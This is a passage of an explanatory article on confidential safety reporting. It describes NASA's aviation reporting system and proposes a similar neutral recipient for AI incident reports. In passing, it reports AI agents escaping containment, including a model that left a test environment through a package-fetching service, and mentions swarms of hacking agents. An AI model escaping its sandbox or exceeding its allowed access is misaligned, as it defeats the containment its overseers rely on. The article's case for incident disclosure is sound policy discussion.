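The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details before they remove the names and publish what other crews need to know. The regulator doesn't use the reports against pilots. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within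 ten days. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes.

The system has collected more than two million reports, so it clearly gets people to report. After a 2001 law gave Danish air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. It is harder to prove that reporting prevents crashes, because flying became far safer over the same decades that aircraft, training and warning systems improved. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots keep quiet.

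A similar system for AI would have protected reports of agents that escaped but did no harm, though not reports of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 50 incidents that it had not made public. In July, it did disclose an incident in which a model escaped a test environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages, according to KQED. Other developers could act on a two-line alert about that kind of weakness without knowing whose model was involved.

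Removing a company's name from a report probably wouldn't hide which company wrote it. Pilots' safety reports are easy to make anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but a report about a swarm of a thousand hacking agents could have come from only a handful of companies. The recipient could hold reports for a few weeks and publish them in batches, but urgent warnings can't wait, so companies would also need a promise that regulators won't use the reports against them.

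California's confidential incident reports come with no such promise, and the state's attorney general can sue the company. Bank supervisors receive confidential reports even though they can punish banks, but they can also inspect the banks' files on site. A regulator without that access has a greater need for a neutral recipient like NASA. The UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, is a plausible candidate.
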